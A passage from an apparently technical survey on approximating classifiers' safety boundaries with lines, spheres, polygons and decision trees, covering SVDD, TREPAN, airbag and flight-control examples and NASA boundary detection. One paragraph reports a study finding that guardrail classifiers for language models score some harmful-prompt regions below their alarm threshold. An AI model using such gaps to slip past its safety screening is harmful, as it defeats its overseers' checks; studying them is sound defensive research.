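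Joining several lines reduces the cost. The engineer divides the x1 axis into k equal parts and connects the points of the curve above the division marks with straight chords. A chord of width h leaves a sliver of area h³/6 between itself and the curve. With k chords of width 1/k, the false alarms come to k × 1/(6k³) = 1/(6k²). Four chords give 1.0%, and the resulting rule labels an input safe if all four of these conditions hold:

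- x2 ≤ 1 − 0.25x1
- x2 ≤ 1.125 − 0.75x1
- x2 ≤ 1.375 − 1.25x1
- x2 ≤ 1.75 − 1.75x1

Four tangents in place of the chords would roughly halve the total error, to about 0.5%, but every error would be false-safe.

Doubling the number of chords cuts the false alarms to a quarter. This takes little computation in two dimensions, where the boundary is a curve. In ten dimensions the boundary has nine dimensions, so halving the width of the pieces in every direction requires 2⁹ = 512 times as many pieces.

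| Surface | Independent numbers | False-safe | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line | 2 | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Cautious line | 2 | 0 | 16.7% |
| Two chords | 4 | 0 | 4.2% |
| Four chords | 8 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Smallest circle round the unsafe region | 3 | 0 | 66.7% |
| Quadratic | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The quadratic is exact because the classifier's own formula is quadratic, which engineers can't count on. The circle does badly because the unsafe region reaches three corners of the square. The smallest circle containing those corners also passes through the fourth, so it covers the whole square and the rule labels everything unsafe.

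### Choosing the coordinates

Changing variables can work as well as fitting a more flexible surface. If the engineer in the example replaces x1 with z = x1², the boundary becomes the straight line x2 + z = 1. Engineers can often find such a variable from the physics of the system. For example, under constant braking, an aircraft's stopping distance is proportional to the square of its speed, so a boundary that curves when plotted against speed may be straight when plotted against speed squared.

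Spheres also depend on the units of the variables. A sphere of radius 10 in knots and metres allows a deviation of 10 knots or 10 metres from its centre. If the engineer switches from metres to feet, the same radius allows only about 3 metres. Engineers therefore usually divide each variable by its typical spread before fitting a sphere.

For images, no rescaling of the raw inputs is enough. A hyperplane over the pixels of a 128 by 128 colour picture has 49,152 weights, each describing the effect of one colour channel at one pixel. If the object in the picture moves slightly to the left, many pixel values change, although a person would hardly see a difference. An engineer can't tell from these weights which property of the scene changes the classifier's answer.

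In 2020, a team at three Dutch universities fitted the surface in different coordinates. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Distances between these lists reflect the content of images better than distances between pixels. People also labelled training images with attributes that they cared about, such as whether a face was smiling, and the team trained a simple model to predict each attribute from the compressed image. To explain the classifier's answer for one image, the method then takes three steps:

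1. Find the nearest training images with the opposite label. Bisect the line from the original image to each of them in the compressed space, and keep the closest boundary point.
2. Generate new points around it by moving in the directions that strengthen or weaken each attribute. Turn each point back into an image and ask the classifier for a label.
3. Fit a hyperplane to these labels, with the attributes as its variables.

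The fitted hyperplane is local, but it has one readable weight per attribute. To test the method against a known boundary, Vlassopoulos and colleagues generated pictures of flowers from five parameters, such as petal length and colour, and assigned the classes with two planes in those parameters. They trained an image classifier that reached 98.75% accuracy, so its boundary had to be close to the planes. On 50 test images, the local hyperplanes agreed with the classifier on 97.0% of the generated points. Their weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.858 to those of the nearest true plane, where 1 means that the directions are identical. A version of LIME that used the same attributes scored 0.570. A single global hyperplane scored 0.403, even though it used the original flower parameters.

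The team also examined a classifier that separated smiling women from everyone else in celebrity photographs. The weights showed that the classifier reacted to open mouths and to blur, neither of which should have mattered. The finding about blur is a good argument for using named attributes, because blur affects the whole picture and a map of important pixels cannot show it.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues could explain only images that kept the same label after compression and reconstruction. About 90% of the flowers and 91% of the faces did, and the tests covered only those images. The attributes can also mislead. If all the men in the labelled pictures have short hair and all the women have long hair, the attribute "male" will partly measure hair length. For a runway classifier, the attribute "wet runway" would partly measure darkness if people had used that label only for pictures taken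 at night.

### Enclosing one class in a sphere

A hyperplane divides the whole space in two, which may extend the safe side far beyond any condition that engineers have tested. A closed shape avoids this by labelling everything outside it unsafe. Support vector data description (SVDD), a method from Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, looks for the smallest sphere that contains one class of data. It can also use examples of the other class to tighten the sphere. For a centre a and a radius R, the method solves

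minimise R² + C₁ Σ ξᵢ + C₂ Σ ξₗ

subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ for each example i of the enclosed class,

and ‖xₗ − a‖² ≥ R² − ξₗ for each example l of the other class.

Each ξ is zero or positive and measures how far an example lies on the wrong side of the sphere. Large values of C₁ and C₂ make the sphere grow or shift to avoid such errors, while small values allow outliers to stay on the wrong side.

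Real safe regions are seldom spherical, so users normally add a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The method then fits the sphere in a transformed space, so the boundary in the original variables can curve or split into separate pieces. An input counts as inside if its weighted similarity to certain training examples, the support vectors, is high enough. A width setting controls how fast similarity falls with distance. If the width is too large, the shape becomes nearly spherical again, and if it is too small, the shape fits tightly around individual examples.

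Carlevaro and Mongelli, in *A New SVDD Approach to Reliable and Explainable AI*, adapted SVDD to find regions with as few false positives as possible. A false positive is an example of the other class inside the region, which is a false-safe error if the region encloses the safe class. Their RadiusReduction procedure trains a sphere once, then reduces its squared radius in small steps until the false-positive rate on test data falls below a chosen limit. A second procedure, ZeroFPRSVDD, repeatedly fits a new description to the points inside the previous one until it meets the limit. Unlike RadiusReduction, which only shrinks the sphere, it can change the region's shape.

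They applied the method to the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard system that either settles at a resting point or diverges, depending on its two starting values. They used simulation to label 300,000 starting points. The classes were so well separated that neither procedure was necessary. The basic description was 98.5% accurate and had no false positives (unsafe points classified as safe), so all its errors were false alarms.

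A harder dataset, from network security, covered DNS tunnelling, in which intruders hide data inside requests to the service that translates website names into addresses. Carlevaro and Mongelli described the traffic with 12 statistics of packet sizes and response times, and used 3,000 samples for training and 2,000 for testing. RadiusReduction reached a false-positive rate of 1.08% with 61 support vectors, and ZeroFPRSVDD reached 0.79% with 31.

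Neither rate is zero, and both measure a different error than in the oscillator test. Here the shape enclosed the attacks, so a false positive was a false alarm, meaning legitimate traffic inside the attack region. The final region flagged less than 1% of legitimate traffic, but 84.7% of the test samples inside it were attacks, so about 15% of its alarms would be false. The procedures don't limit missed attacks. Anyone who adapts them for safety has to check which class the shape encloses.

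Carlevaro and Mongelli use the phrase "zero statistical error" for a region with no false positives in the available data, and they distinguish this from a formal proof. The resulting surface is called a sphere, but with a kernel it is harder to read than an ordinary sphere because its description consists of the support vectors. 31 support vectors with 12 values each make 372 numbers, plus their weights. This is one reason they also extracted if-then rules from the region.

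A later method replaces the trial-and-error shrinking with a calculation. Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, start from any classifier with an adjustable threshold and use fresh labelled examples to set it. They want to be confident, except with probability δ, that no more than a share ε of all inputs are unsafe and yet inside the safe region. A sufficient number of examples is

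n ≥ (7.47/ε) ln(1/δ),

and the threshold may leave fewer than r = εn/2 (rounded up) of the unsafe examples inside the region.

With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, n is 2,238 and r is 12. In the unit square, the engineer would draw 2,238 random inputs and slide the line x1 + x2 = t toward the origin until only 11 unsafe inputs remained on its safe side. The line would typically stop near t = 1.09, with false-safe errors on about 0.5% of the square and false alarms on about 8%. The false-alarm rate is half that of the cautious line, but the engineer accepts a small, limited risk of false-safe errors. The 1% limit is on false-safe errors as a share of all inputs, so unsafe inputs can make up somewhat more than 1% of those the line accepts. The limit holds only while new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples.

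### Hard limits on one kind of error

Engineers can also build caution into the fit from the start. Abuaish, Srinivasan and Vela (2022), in *Geometry of Radial Basis Neural Networks for Safety Biased Approximation of Unsafe Regions*, do this for robots that have to map obstacles while moving. Their surface is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0, with positive values of f on the unsafe side. They solve

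minimise Σ ξⱼ

subject to f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every unsafe example i,

and f(xⱼ) ≤ −1 + ξⱼ with ξⱼ ≥ 0 for every safe example j.

Only safe examples can break their conditions, each with a penalty of ξⱼ, so the solution may include false alarms but no false-safe errors on the examples. If the engineer in the unit-square case allowed only straight lines and had enough examples, these conditions would rule out the least-squares line and leave only lines at least as strict as the cautious one.

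The function f is a weighted sum of fixed bell-shaped bumps, centred at chosen points, and powers of those bumps. The surface can curve, but every condition is linear in the unknown weights, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly and to a global optimum. For a simulated car on a curved road, seven bumps along the middle of the lane were enough, and the fit took 10 milliseconds. A simulated robot with a laser scanner refitted its local boundary in 18 milliseconds on average, fast enough for 50 updates a second. An earlier method that trained a deep network for a similar task took 98 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Fitting the robot's whole map at once took 3.9 seconds.

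The guarantee covers the sampled points and extends to the space between them only if the samples are dense enough. In the robot test, the local boundary cut into the sides of obstacles that the scanner hadn't yet seen, so it labelled parts of those obstacles safe. Abuaish and colleagues state that no method can guarantee safety where the sensors don't measure the space as needed.

Hard conditions also make the fit sensitive to wrong labels. If a sensor fault causes the safe input (0.2, 0.2) in the unit square to be labeled unsafe, the cautious line has to move below it, and the area that any straight line can mark off as safe drops from 50% of the square to at most 12.5%. When a refit suddenly shrinks the safe region, engineers should check for a wrong label by repeating the measurement before they accept the new surface.

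### When one convex shape is not enough

Spheres, ellipsoids and planes joined by "and" all enclose convex regions, in which the straight line between any two points stays inside the region. If the true safe region isn't convex, any of these shapes that encloses all of it must also include unsafe inputs.

The error can be large. Suppose the safe region consists of two discs of radius 1 whose centres are 4 apart. The smallest circle enclosing both has radius 3 and area 9π, while the discs have a total area of only 2π. A rule that labels the whole circle safe therefore makes false-safe errors on about 78% of its area. Shrinking the circle around its centre does not solve the problem, because the centre lies in the gap between the discs and a circle of radius less than 1 contains no safe inputs.

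If the shape encloses the unsafe class instead, the extra area causes false alarms. The unit square is a mild example. Its unsafe region isn't convex, and the smallest convex shape that contains it is everything above the line x2 = 1 − x1. The 16.7% of false alarms from the cautious line therefore come from using a convex shape for that region.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) studied guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts to language models for harmful content. It fitted a single box around a classifier's internal representations of harmful prompts. A box is easy to use in a formal proof, but it enclosed too much space, and the harmful prompts were especially scattered in the larger model. The paper also fitted mixtures of Gaussians, which can cover a scattered class with several ellipsoids. Even with the tighter shapes, every classifier in the study scored some points inside the harmful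 regions below its alarm threshold. Several of the known harmful prompts used to build the regions also scored well below it.

Engineers can test for this failure before fitting a shape by taking random pairs of safe inputs and querying the classifier at points on the line between them. If any of these points are unsafe, the safe region isn't convex. By this test, the "ship" region of the network that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary studied isn't convex. After fitting, errors that cluster in one part of the shape also suggest this failure, whereas ordinary fitting errors form a thin strip along the whole boundary.

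### Joining many pieces

Non-convex regions require pieces joined by "or" as well as "and". The *Geometric Mixture Classifier (GMC)* (2025) gives each class several hyperplanes and blends them into a soft union. On two interlocking half-moons, a standard non-convex test, several planes each cover part of the curved boundary. On handwritten digits, the classifier used more planes for complicated shapes such as 8 than for simple ones such as 1. A user can see which plane contributed most to each prediction.

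*Global Translation of Classification Models* (2022) introduced MTRE-PAN, which builds polygons around the boundary of an existing black-box classifier. It samples inputs, labels them with the classifier, and uses a linear support vector machine to find the line or hyperplane that best separates the labels. It then repeats this on each side of the split. The splits form a decision tree, and each leaf is a polygon. If all the samples in a polygon have the same label, the polygon gets that label. Otherwise it must contain part of the boundary, and it stays "uncertain" until further splits divide it. The uncertain polygons form a band around the boundary, and the band gets thinner as the tree grows.

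TREPAN, a method from the 1990s, also extracts a tree from a classifier by querying it. The version compared with MTRE-PAN splits on one variable at a time, so its leaves are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Boxes can only approximate a slanted boundary in steps, while MTRE-PAN can follow it with one cut. On a classifier whose boundary was a circle, trees of depth 12 had 305 leaves with MTRE-PAN and 775 with TREPAN, with similar fidelity. Almerri's *Global Translation of Machine Learning Models to Interpretable Models* also compares the methods on neural networks trained on three public datasets (abalone age, census income and diabetes). On all three, MTRE-PAN produced fewer leaves and agreed with the network more often.

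The networks were small, with two hidden layers no wider than the input, so the results may not carry over to large ones. The circle also shows why the choice of surface family matters. An engineer can describe a circle with three numbers, but 305 polygons are too many to review by hand. Each split is also harder to read than in TREPAN, because it combines all the variables instead of comparing one with a limit. *Pareto-optimal trees and Pareto forest* (De Santis, Patria and Puerto, 2026) treats the choice between hyperplane trees and support vector machines as a trade-off and computes the best compromises.

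MTRE-PAN labels each polygon from samples, so a polygon labelled safe can still contain a small unsafe pocket. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) computes regions with a proof of how the network behaves at every point inside them.

An approximation can have more pieces than its reported size suggests. *Prototype-pairs Decomposition for Extracting Simple and Meaningful Rules* (Blachnik, Kordos and Dąbrowski, 2025) divides the data into regions, each around a pair of typical examples from opposite classes, and fits a small decision tree in each. On six datasets it reports 7 to 27 leaves, against 185 to 882 for a single tree of about the same accuracy. But these must be averages per region, since one dataset has 33 regions and only 15 leaves. Multiplying by the number of regions gives totals of about 44 to 655, and on two of the six datasets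 the total is higher than for the single tree. The method does make individual decisions easier to explain, because a user has to read only one small tree, but an authority that wants to check the whole boundary would have to read all of them.

### Coefficients that change with every fit

A surface can fit well even though its coefficients mean very little. This happens when two variables nearly always move together. Suppose that an engineer fits a landing rule to airspeed a and ground speed g, both in knots, and that all the data come from calm days on which the two differ by at most 2 knots. These three rules then give almost the same answers:

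- 0.5a + 0.5g < 150
- a < 150
- 1.5a − 0.5g < 150

The left sides of the first and last rules differ by a − g, which is at most 2 knots in the data, so a few extra landings could change which rule the fit produces. In the last rule, a higher ground speed makes the landing look safer, which is wrong on a short runway. Measuring fidelity on calm days wouldn't reveal the problem, but in a 30-knot headwind the two left sides would differ by 30 knots.

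The engineer can easily check whether the coefficients are stable by refitting the surface many times on random resamples of the data. If they change sharply or switch sign, no one should use them as an explanation. The engineer should also compare the labels that the refitted surfaces assign across the whole operating domain, because disagreement shows where the data don't determine the boundary. With a black-box classifier or a simulator, the engineer can locate the boundary there by querying inputs where airspeed and ground speed differ widely. If such queries aren't possible, the engineer can fit the surface using only one of the two speeds and restrict the rule to light winds.

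More flexible surfaces are more prone to this, since a quadratic in ten variables has 65 parameters to fit. The settings of the fitting method also matter. Carlevaro and colleagues warn that choices such as the kernel can dramatically affect a classifier's predictions, so they calibrate a set of candidates before choosing one.

Two sound methods can disagree about the same classifier. On one real-world dataset, LIME and the method of Vlassopoulos and colleagues led to opposite conclusions about a feature's importance. LIME samples around the input and can average over a long stretch of boundary, while the other method samples around the nearest boundary point. An engineer who reports a coefficient therefore also needs to report which part of the boundary it describes.

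## Extracting decision trees and rules

At each step, a decision tree compares one input variable with a limit, for example by checking whether airspeed is at most 140 knots, and the result determines the next comparison. Each path ends in a leaf that holds a label, so a path is an if-then rule. The inputs that satisfy the rule form a box with sides parallel to the axes. The main reason to copy a classifier with a tree is that people can read the rules one at a time, without having to interpret coefficients.

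### Why slanted boundaries need many leaves

Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed over the unit square and a classifier labels them safe when x1 + x2 is at most 1. A single straight line reproduces this boundary exactly, but a tree can only approximate it in steps. With L leaves, the best staircase leaves L triangles between the steps and the line, each with area 1/(2L²), so the tree disagrees with the classifier on 1/(2L) of the square. That is 25% with two leaves, 5% with ten and 1% with fifty.

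About half of those errors are false-safe relative to the classifier. Avoiding all of them requires keeping the staircase below the line, and the tree then needs 99 leaves to bring false alarms down to 1%. The number of leaves needed rises with the number of variables. If the boundary is a plane that slants in three variables, halving the error takes about four times as many leaves.

A limit on airspeed plus tailwind is a slanted boundary of this kind. If the engineer adds their sum, ground speed, as an input variable, the tree needs only one comparison. Each leaf can also hold a formula instead of a fixed label or number. *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (2025) did this for the controller of a simulated chemical reactor. Leaves with nonlinear formulas approximated the controller more accurately than leaves with constants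 or linear formulas, but they are harder to read.

### Extraction step by step

Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data because every split divides the examples. After five even splits, 400 examples leave only about 13 in each branch. A classifier that answers queries removes this limit, since engineers can generate as many new inputs as they like and have the classifier label them. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built TREPAN on this idea. It works as follows:

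1. Label the training examples with the network, ignoring their original labels.
2. Pick the branch where a split could remove the most disagreement. This is the branch with the highest product of two estimates: the share of inputs that reach it, and the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. Generate random inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that branch, and label them with the network, until there are at least 1,000 examples.
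4. Choose the split that best separates the labels.
5. Turn a branch into a leaf once there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of its inputs have the same label. Stop altogether at a size limit, which was 15 splits in the tests.

TREPAN's splits can also take the form "at least m of these n conditions". For example, a split in a tree for landings might test whether at least two of three conditions hold, namely a wet runway, a tailwind above 10 knots and a heavy aircraft. This is shorter than listing every combination.

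Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

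On the protein-coding task, TREPAN copied the network with a tree that had 10 splits on average, while C4.5's tree had 155. TREPAN's tree was also slightly more accurate.

The fifth step is too lenient for safety work, because the network can label as unsafe up to 5% of the inputs in a leaf labelled safe. The engineer would have to lower that limit and make more queries. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) treats a rule as true only if it holds for every input, and even with more queries, sampling can't prove that.

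TREPAN also draws each variable separately, so it may query the network about an airliner's weight combined with a glider's airspeed. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, first fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training data, which preserves some of the links between variables, and then sample from the part of the mixture inside the branch. An earlier method, born-again trees, sampled from the whole distribution and discarded everything outside the branch, which would leave only about one sample in a thousand after ten even splits.

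The algorithm chooses splits using Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. A branch with equal numbers of safe and unsafe inputs has an impurity of 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. If a split produces two equal halves, one 10% unsafe and the other 90% unsafe, each has an impurity of 0.18, so the gain, or reduction in impurity, is 0.32. The algorithm makes the split with the largest gain anywhere in the tree, and stops when the tree reaches a chosen size or no split reduces impurity.

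Bastani and colleagues prove that with enough samples, the extracted tree approaches the one that the same procedure would build from unlimited data. The proof concerns stability and does not limit how far that tree can differ from the classifier. In practice, stability improved slowly as samples increased. When they extracted ten trees from the same classifier, an average of 52% of corresponding splits were identical with 2,000 samples per split, and 67% with 20,000. For born-again trees, the figures were 22% and 25%.

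### The diabetes and cart-pole tests

Bastani and colleagues tested the method on a random forest (a classifier that combines many trees) that predicted diabetes risk from 384 facts about each patient. They used records of 578 patients from one healthcare provider, 404 of them for training. The forest performed poorly, with an F1 score of only 0.24. At every size tested, their trees had higher fidelity to the forest than born-again trees or trees from the standard program CART. Their trees also did better than CART's on all twelve further problems, though often only slightly. For a controller that drives a car up a hill, their fidelity was 81.3%, compared with 78.6% for CART's.

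A physician who looked at the diabetes tree noticed that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it labelled those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. The physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. The records were consistent with this explanation, since similar patients with no previous visits had a higher risk than those with one. A hospital that followed the forest's predictions might have withdrawn help from patients who were benefiting from it. A ranking of variables by overall influence would not have revealed the problem, because none of these diagnoses was in the top 40.

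The cart-pole test used a controller that pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The cart's position along the track shouldn't matter, and the controller should treat left and right alike. But the extracted tree's decisions depended on position and differed between left and right, probably because the training simulations always started near the same place, with the pole usually falling to the left first. An engineer who saw this would know to test the controller from other starting positions.

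Bastani and colleagues tested whether people could use the trees by asking 46 machine-learning graduate students questions about a 31-node diabetes tree and a shorter list of rules. The students answered more accurately with the tree (p = 0.02). The biggest difficulty with the list was that each rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. When asked which part of the model mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly from the tree and 65% from the list. For the cart-pole controller, the difference between a 15-node tree and a set of rules wasn't significant. Pilots and certification staff might find trees harder than machine-learning students do.

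### Trees too large to read

A tree with 15 or 31 nodes fits on a page, but many extracted trees are far larger. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves from networks trained on control tasks by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The trees scored about as well as the networks on simple tasks, but the tree scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898 for a simulated running robot, and 1,815 against 3,917 for a walking robot.

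Pruning can make trees readable, with some loss of performance. On a simulated moon landing, the full tree earned 89.8% of the network's reward. After pruning, a tree with 126 leaves earned 62.1% and one with 32 leaves earned 78.4%. Rewards varied so much between landings that part of this difference may be chance.

The pruning method that generally worked best removes the branches that the controller uses least. In a safety monitor, those may be the branches that handle emergencies. Ringer and Tokic undo a pruning step if it lowers the average reward too much, but this protects an emergency branch only if the test runs include that emergency.

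### Dividing the flight envelope

Aircraft designers already divide flight conditions into boxes by hand. Many high-performance aircraft are unstable by design and rely on flight control laws, the algorithms that translate the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. Before such an aircraft flies, experts must clear these laws across the flight envelope, the range of conditions it is meant to fly in. They calculate stability margins at thousands of points, including the gain margin, which is how much the control loop's amplification could change before the aircraft became unstable. They then group the points into regions with similar behaviour and decide where to restrict flight.

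Bonalumi, Raciti and Amigoni, in *Supporting Stability Analysis of Aircraft Flight Control Laws* (2025), automated the grouping with a tree fitted to calculated margins rather than a classifier's labels. At each step, the method tries cuts along Mach number, airspeed, angle of attack and load factor (the acceleration on the aircraft in multiples of gravity). It fits a linear formula to the margins on each side and keeps the cut that makes the worse of the two fits as good as possible. The method requires each fit to stay at or below every calculated margin on its side, so it can't make a false-safe error at those points. Ordinary least squares would overstate some of the margins because it runs through the middle of the points. Between the calculated points, the real margin could still be lower than the fit.

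With experts from the manufacturer Leonardo, they designed two artificial datasets of about 1,000 points each. The experts checked whether each tree's regions matched the trends they would look for in plots of margin against one variable at a time. The tree for the first dataset had six regions, with cuts at airspeeds of 147, 230, 310, 427 and 485 knots. The experts approved because the clearest trends followed airspeed. But the dataset's designers had defined the weak zones partly by Mach number, which appears in none of the cuts. Pruning reduced the second tree from ten regions to four and kept both the severe loss of margin at low airspeeds and the milder loss at high ones.

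The experts judged the results by eye, and nobody measured how much time the method saved or tried it on a real clearance campaign. With those caveats, the method suits the job well, because the experts already define regions as boxes and make the final decision themselves.

### A tree in charge of a power grid

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, went further by replacing the network with the extracted tree. Their simulated grid had 14 substations and 20 lines. The controller could choose among 219 actions, most of which switched equipment between busbars, the conductors that join lines in a substation. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, recorded its choices whenever a line exceeded 85% of its thermal limit, and fitted a tree with 100 leaves to those choices.

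The tree chose the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test states and one of its top three in 99.9%. The second figure was easier to reach because the network chose one of the same two actions much of the time. One leaf of the tree covered 89.6% of the samples.

In 100 new simulations of up to three weeks each, the tree kept the grid running to the end in 59, the network in 37, and a controller that did nothing in 3. The tree could outperform the network it copied because the network was only partly trained and chose its actions with some randomness, while the tree always made the same choice in the same state. Because fidelity measures agreement with the network, the tree's improvements would count as errors.

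The averages also don't show that the tree briefly pushed a line above 1.2 times its thermal limit in one simulation it completed. The simulator allows short overloads, but a real operator would have had less room for anything else to go wrong. The tree relied mainly on which busbar each piece of equipment was connected to, whereas the network relied mainly on line loading, so the tree might choose badly when a familiar layout carries unfamiliar loads. Dmitruka and Freivalds describe the tree as a candidate controller, "not a safety-certified system". They say a real deployment would need hard limits on the tree's actions, checks for equipment failures, and a conservative fallback for unfamiliar conditions.

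### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people making high-stakes decisions should train an interpretable model from the start instead of copying an opaque one. A simple copy that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary. If the copy matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong about the original the other 10%, and a user who can't tell when has no reason to trust either model.

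A copy can also match the original model's outputs while relying on different variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. The power-grid tree has the same weakness when used as an explanation, since it reproduces many of the network's outputs from different variables.

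Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a program called CORELS produced three if-then rules, based on age, sex and number of past offences, that had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data, and understanding the models helped the team find and fix errors in it. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would require developers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

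### Training the simple model directly

Nusser, Otte and colleagues at Siemens and the University of Magdeburg had already used this approach for airbags, in *Learning Verifiable Ensembles for Classification Problems with High Safety Requirements*. They report that an airbag can fire only once and, in a frontal crash, has to do so within 15 to 30 milliseconds. There are too few crash tests to estimate the risk of error statistically, so the team wanted experts to be able to inspect the whole decision boundary.

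*Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications* (Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann, 2008) describes a way to combine several small classifiers, each with only two or three input variables, so that an expert can see each classifier's whole boundary in one plot. The engineer first names a preferred class that no submodel may misclassify in the training data. Under this condition, the program finds the pair of variables that correctly classifies the most examples of the other class. It then trains another submodel on the examples that the first one missed, and repeats this step for later submodels. The ensemble assigns an input to the other class if any submodel does.

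The airbag results, from a paper in Mikut and Reischl's *Proceedings 17. Workshop Computational Intelligence* (2007), are based on 40 crash tests with 30 input variables and about 40,000 points in time. Four two-variable submodels, two for each of two groups of crashes, fired in every test that required it and never fired when they shouldn't have. A tree-structured version, which didn't use the experts' division of crashes into groups, needed ten submodels and missed some crashes. Even if the 40 tests had been a fresh random sample, a perfect score would only put the failure rate below about 7% with 95% confidence. The experts' inspection of the four plots therefore matters more than the score.

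Submodels with two variables aren't always enough. In an artificial example with three variables, one class surrounds the origin and the other forms three clusters, one along each axis. In any two-variable plot, the cluster on the third axis overlaps the central group. When the central group was the preferred class, two submodels together missed only 4 of the 150 outer points. But no two-variable submodel could meet the condition when the outer clusters were preferred, so the team had to construct a new variable from two of the originals, which experts would find harder to interpret. An engineer may therefore be unable to rule out the more dangerous error without giving up some readability.

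### When a copy is still useful

Rudin's case is strongest against copies that serve as explanations. A simple model can also act as a guard for a classifier that stays in use, overriding it in conditions that the simple model labels unsafe. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a related device called a shield, which provably keeps a reinforcement-learning agent within stated safety constraints during training and use. A guard doesn't need to match the classifier everywhere or use the same variables. If an aircraft lands only when both the classifier and a simple rule label the landing safe, adding the rule may cause more false alarms, but it can't make the system accept an unsafe landing that the classifier alone would have rejected.

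However, a guard that always agreed with the classifier would never override it. To catch the classifier's errors, engineers have to fit or correct the guard using simulations or records of the real system.

The case for keeping the complex classifier depends on how much accuracy it adds. In Craven and Shavlik's tests, the networks beat C4.5's trees by 3 to 13.5 percentage points. Rudin would object that C4.5 is a weak baseline, because it chooses splits one at a time and can produce 200 conditions where five would do. The tests therefore don't rule out that a better simple model could have matched the networks' accuracy.

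When the inputs are a few dozen meaningful measurements, as in the airbag data, Rudin is right that engineers should train a simple model first and keep it if it performs as well as a complex one. A guard makes more sense when the classifier's inputs are camera images but the danger depends on a few measured quantities. For an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, a guard could use speed and distance from the centreline, provided those measurements don't come from the same camera. Engineers would still have to test two models, as Rudin warns, but they could check the guard without understanding how the network processes an image.

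## NASA's geometric safety boundaries for aircraft systems

Yuning He, Johann Schumann and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center have simulated several aircraft systems, located their safety boundaries, and described those boundaries with formulas. In one case they also used the result to monitor the system while it ran. They usually look for the hazard boundary of the simulated system, even when that system contains a neural network.

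Yuning He developed the method in a 2012 doctoral thesis, *Variable-length Functional Output Prediction and Boundary Detection*. The group later built it into two software tools, MARGInS (Model-based Analysis of Realizable Goals in Systems) and SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI).

The thesis studies the Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS), which NASA has flown on a piloted F-15 jet. The system's neural networks keep learning during flight to compensate for damage such as a stuck rudder. Bad learning can make the aircraft unstable, and severe damage can invalidate the mathematical proof of stability. To find out which settings are safe, Yuning He varied 11 parameters in a simulator, including stick sensitivity, controller gains and the networks' learning rates. A run counted as a success if it lasted the full 20 seconds and as a failure if the simulator stopped early, typically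 because a variable had grown out of bounds.

### The first runs

Dividing each of the 11 parameters into five ranges gives 5^11, or about 49 million, combinations. Yuning He instead ran 967 simulations, using a scheme that includes every combination of ranges for any three parameters. The scheme relies on the observation from software testing that most faults depend on a single variable, fewer on two, and hardly any on four or more. In a test of NASA air-traffic software cited in the thesis, about 6,100 cases covered almost as much of the code as the full set of 81 million.

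If an unsafe region depends on at most three parameters and includes a full range of each, at least one of these runs must fall in it, but a smaller region may contain none. Starting from three-way combinations also did worse than expected in a five-variable test with a known boundary. Starting from a Latin hypercube, which spreads points evenly along each variable, gave a much more accurate estimate of it.

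### Choosing each further run

A fast statistical model of the simulator, called a surrogate, is trained on the results, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0. It predicts a value ŷ(x) for any untried input x. The estimated boundary is where ŷ(x) = 0.5.

The surrogate is a collection of decision trees with a simple model in each leaf. Before any data arrive, a branch at depth D splits again with probability 0.95/(1 + D)². This is 95% at the top of the tree, 24% one level down and 11% two levels down, so the model favours small trees unless the data support larger ones. When a new result arrives, each tree can stay as it is, add a split near the new point or remove one. The software then copies the trees that fit the result best and drops others. The model is Bayesian because it combines an initial preference with the evidence. The variation among the trees' predictions, together with the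 uncertainty within each leaf, gives a standard deviation σ(x) for every prediction.

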